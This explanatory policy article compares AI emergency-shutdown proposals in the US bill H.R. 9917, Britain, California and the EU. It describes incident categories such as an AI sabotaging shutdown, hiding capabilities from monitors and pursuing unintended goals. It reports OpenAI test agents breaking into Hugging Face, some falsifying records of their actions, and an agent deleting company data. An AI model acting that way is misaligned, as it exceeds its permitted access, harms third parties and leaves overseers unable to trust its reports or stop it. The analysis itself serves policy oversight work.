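The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill in the House of Representatives (H.R. 9917), would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to stop their models.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips would use that much in about two weeks. The bill covers a company only if it offers such a system, or a product built on it, to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore release a very capable model and stay outside the law until the year after its revenue from the model reached $500 million. DHS would have to update both definitions within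 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so it could close this gap.

CISA, which is part of DHS, would write the detailed rules. Each company would have to be able to:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers who depend on it to a backup or an older version. CISA could decide against these and require only the four basic abilities.

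The bill doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown. It also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. If a switch failed during an attack because of a bug, the company could probably avoid a penalty by fixing the bug in that time.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an emergency order through CISA's director. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and activity records, and tell affected users where it could. DHS would then check that the company had complied.

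A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford the larger fine. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might choose to pay it for a while. DHS could also have the Attorney General sue, and a court order would be harder to defy by simply paying a fine.

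Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If there isn't one, he will have to reintroduce the bill, but he will then be in the leadership of a Democratic majority.

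### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
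- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires damage, so DHS could sometimes act before an AI system had destroyed anything. But it could not issue an order just because an incident seemed likely. If intelligence officials learned that an attacker was about to use a hosted model to launch a wiper, the company would need to be able to suspend the account, but DHS could not yet use its emergency power to order the suspension.

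The word "unintended" is ambiguous when a person is behind the attack. Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to erase $200 million worth of data. The criminal intended the damage, but the AI company did not. The bill mentions operators and users separately, which suggests that the company is the operator and the criminal is a user. On that reading, the attack counts as an incident. But a criminal who builds an agent on top of the model might also be an operator, and the company's lawyers could then argue that the attack doesn't count because an operator intended the damage.

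The same reading probably makes the loss-of-control category broader than the sponsors want, because that category has no minimum damage. If a user's goals don't count as the operator's, almost any successful misuse of a model could qualify, including a teenager getting it to write a crude virus. Congress could fix both problems by listing deliberate misuse separately, with its own damage threshold.

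### Three known cases

The bill would probably have made no difference to JADEPUFFER, the June attack in which an agent encrypted and deleted a company's data. Nobody has published a loss near $100 million. The attacker did not sell an AI service, so DHS could not have ordered the attacker's own system to stop. If Microsoft's researchers are right that the model was open-weight, there may have been no company to receive an order. If the model was hosted, its developer could have suspended the account, but only after somebody traced the attack to it.

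The destructive prompt in Amazon Q's 2025 update would not have led to an order either, because AWS found no damage. But the bill requires the ability to suspend a pattern of use, which would have suited this case well. Every copy of the bad update carried the same prompt, and the prompt could do nothing unless a model responded. With that ability, Amazon could have refused the prompt even on computers whose owners had not removed the update. Whether the bill would cover Amazon Q depends on the computing power behind its model and on its revenue.

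The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closest to what the sponsors had in mind, since the agents pursued goals OpenAI had not set and some falsified records of what they had done. But the bill covers its four kinds of incident only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during a structured test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or getting it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. Another company's production servers hardly fit that description, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

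The exclusion is sensible because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they might test less if every bad result could bring a government order. A narrower exclusion could end as soon as the system reached a machine outside the test, as the agents did when they got to Hugging Face.

Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would cover the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had not released it. The bill may still cover it, because offering a system to others is part of the test for which companies are covered, and OpenAI sells other models. Some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

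Even with clearer wording, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that it was probably responsible, so its report would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. DHS could have acted on OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July and stopped the research model a few days sooner than OpenAI did.

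### Open-weight models that other people run

A developer can't stop a copy of its model on someone else's computer. H.R. 9917 would require a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and it is unclear whether that includes copies other people have downloaded. If it does, a covered company could not legally publish the weights of a large model. Otherwise, the company would have to be able to stop only the copies it runs itself.

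The second reading seems more likely, because a ban on publishing large models would be a major policy and the bill would probably state it openly. When CISA updates the definitions, it would have to consider how a developer makes its weights available, so it could also settle the question by rule. Companies that host open-weight models for others could fall under the bill too, if they earned enough from them. That would let DHS stop an attacker who rents a large open-weight model from a big cloud company, but not one who runs the model on their own chips.

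### Last-resort powers in Britain

In UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules for protecting essential computer systems. The clause would allow ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs supported it, as did one independent.

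The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Such a risk includes large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, and severe harm to human life on a large scale. The clause covers AI systems acting on their own or under a person's direction, so it avoids the problem that the word "unintended" creates in the American wording.

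Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for receiving orders and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. The Secretary of State would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If officials enforced the rules by closing a site or turning off its systems, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

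UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that the House of Commons finished with the bill on 16 June 2026. Sobel's clause evidently did not make it into the bill, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a very similar one in the House of Lords. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers companies that offer AI systems on a substantial scale. Under it, operators and AI companies that failed to prepare could face up to two years in prison or a fine.

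The two versions would treat an incident like the one at Hugging Face differently. Sobel's applies only if the AI system is available to many people in the UK or to essential services, which would exclude an internal research model. Clement-Jones's applies to any AI system operating from a data centre. If a developer lost control of test agents in a British data centre and the agents threatened the power grid, only Clement-Jones's version would clearly let ministers shut the data centre down.

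Clement-Jones said the power would be a way to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, which cites the BBC. The text is somewhat narrower than that. A minister could use the power only after an important network had been compromised, though this could be before a hospital or power company stopped working.

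### What the British government wants instead

On 11 September, the UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch. Its spokesperson said that Britain could not stop models from being developed or misused abroad and that companies were responsible for making their products safe, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). Officials were considering other targeted measures.

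Critics of the power also point out that some AI attacks were largely over before anyone discovered them. Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports this objection and the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks having shutdown switches is better than not having them, but wants British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development.

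Ministers could use a broader power already in the bill to direct regulated organisations to act against national security risks, and such a direction would override other legal duties, according to a briefing on Mondaq. The bill regulates most data centres with a capacity of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for its own computing. A minister might therefore be able to order a data centre to switch off an AI system. Clement-Jones disputes that existing law gives the government a clear power to do this. A general power to give directions also doesn't ensure that anyone has rehearsed a shutdown.

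Parliament might not see every such direction. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer complained that a minister had told him some part of Parliament could examine even secret directions, but had then worded this assurance slightly differently in a letter (Hansard, 2026).

On 19 October, the government proposed its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. The government would set out the details in regulations after consulting the industry.

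Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the proposed British rules would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. She argues that a developer could come under the rules simply because an energy company or data centre used its model, even an open-weight one. Because Britain depends on foreign models, she worries that stricter rules would delay access to tools its defenders need. She cites research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States.

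Jack Miller, chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, thinks the amendment is too weak. Stricter monitoring rules could benefit his company. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the government could collect information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting a near miss would be voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

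Both critics could be right, since a power can cover many companies without making them report useful warnings. Neither critic describes the amendment as a power to shut anything down. The Lords added the clause on AI agents, and MPs have since debated it. Both Houses must agree on the wording before the bill can become law.

### California and the European Union

California's proposal would let state officials halt an AI model, but apparently not close a data centre. A state report published on 16 November recommends allowing an immediate halt when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Unlike H.R. 9917, the proposal would let officials act before an incident happens.

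Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the immediate danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order in the meantime. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards. The report also recommends giving licensed outside organisations enough access to test models and requiring them to send their full findings to regulators. This could give officials better evidence before an emergency.

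The recommendations have no legal force unless the state legislature adopts them, and Congress could limit what California may do. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in the House, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws. The original version might leave California able to order a shutdown but unable to require the outside audits that would help it decide when to order one.

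The EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. TechRadar notes that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest ones to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against intruders and report serious incidents. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

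These powers apply to the company that supplies a model. The Commission cannot use them to close a data centre, although a company that withdrew its model from the EU would presumably stop serving European customers from every site. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an internal model like OpenAI's. The Commission would normally need to gather evidence before acting, so Article 93 is more useful against a model with a known, lasting flaw than against a wiper that finishes in an hour.

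### Who should decide, and on what evidence?

| | H.R. 9917 | British last-resort clause | California report | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | State officials | European Commission |
| What must be true | An incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has compromised a network, with a catastrophic risk | Compelling evidence of an imminent threat | Action is necessary and appropriate |
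| What they could stop | A large company's model or some of its users | A data centre or an AI system | A model | A model's supply in the EU |
| Main form of review | Secretary, then federal appeals court | Parliament, and the High Court after enforcement | Court | EU court, for fines |

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that companies should not be the only ones deciding whether to stop a dangerous model. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Lieu also wants the government to have a clear process for ordering a shutdown.

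The events of 2026 support both of their points. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm, and a company that would lose revenue from a shutdown has a reason to wait for more proof. The restrictions on Anthropic's models show that the government may act anyway, using a law written for another purpose. A dedicated law could at least require officials to choose a proportionate measure and explain it.

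Critics are mainly concerned that legislators are creating a drastic power without settling how officials may use it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal and national security publication Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) call it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary, a political appointee, could order a shutdown even if both officials the bill requires them to consult objected. The Secretary would have to report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. The British clause includes a seven-day limit and a public debate, which would make it harder to use an order to punish a company for political reasons.

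It is less clear what an order would switch off. Under H.R. 9917, an order could apply to one account or to a model that millions of people use. It must be proportionate, and CISA must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Sobel's clause would let ministers close an entire data centre without first considering whether a narrower step would work. California's report recommends requiring the least restrictive measure, which would better protect hospitals and other customers. That requirement should allow for uncertainty, or officials might lose an hour proving that suspending an account was not enough.

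The "kill switch" proposals differ in how much evidence they require. Requiring compelling evidence protects companies against false alarms, but that evidence may not exist until most of the damage is done. The British test of reasonable grounds is easier to meet, but it still requires officials to connect the compromise to an AI system, and OpenAI needed nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. H.R. 9917 doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be.

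One solution is to require less evidence for smaller or shorter orders. Officials could suspend an account for six hours on reasonable suspicion, but would need compelling evidence to stop a whole model for a week. Companies could take the narrow steps themselves, and the government could step in if they refused or if an attack involved several companies.

Supporters and critics could also agree on faster review. Suppose that stopping a model costs its users and owner $100 million a day, and that in a real attack it would prevent $800 million of damage on the first day. An immediate shutdown would then be worth its first-day cost if the chance of a real attack were above 12.5 percent, so suspending every order until an appeal was over would be a bad rule. But under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could take five days to answer a company's request, and a mistaken order would cost at least $500 million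 in that time. A judge who could hear the case within a day would limit the loss to about $100 million, provided that DHS could show the court its evidence in secret when publishing it would help the attacker.
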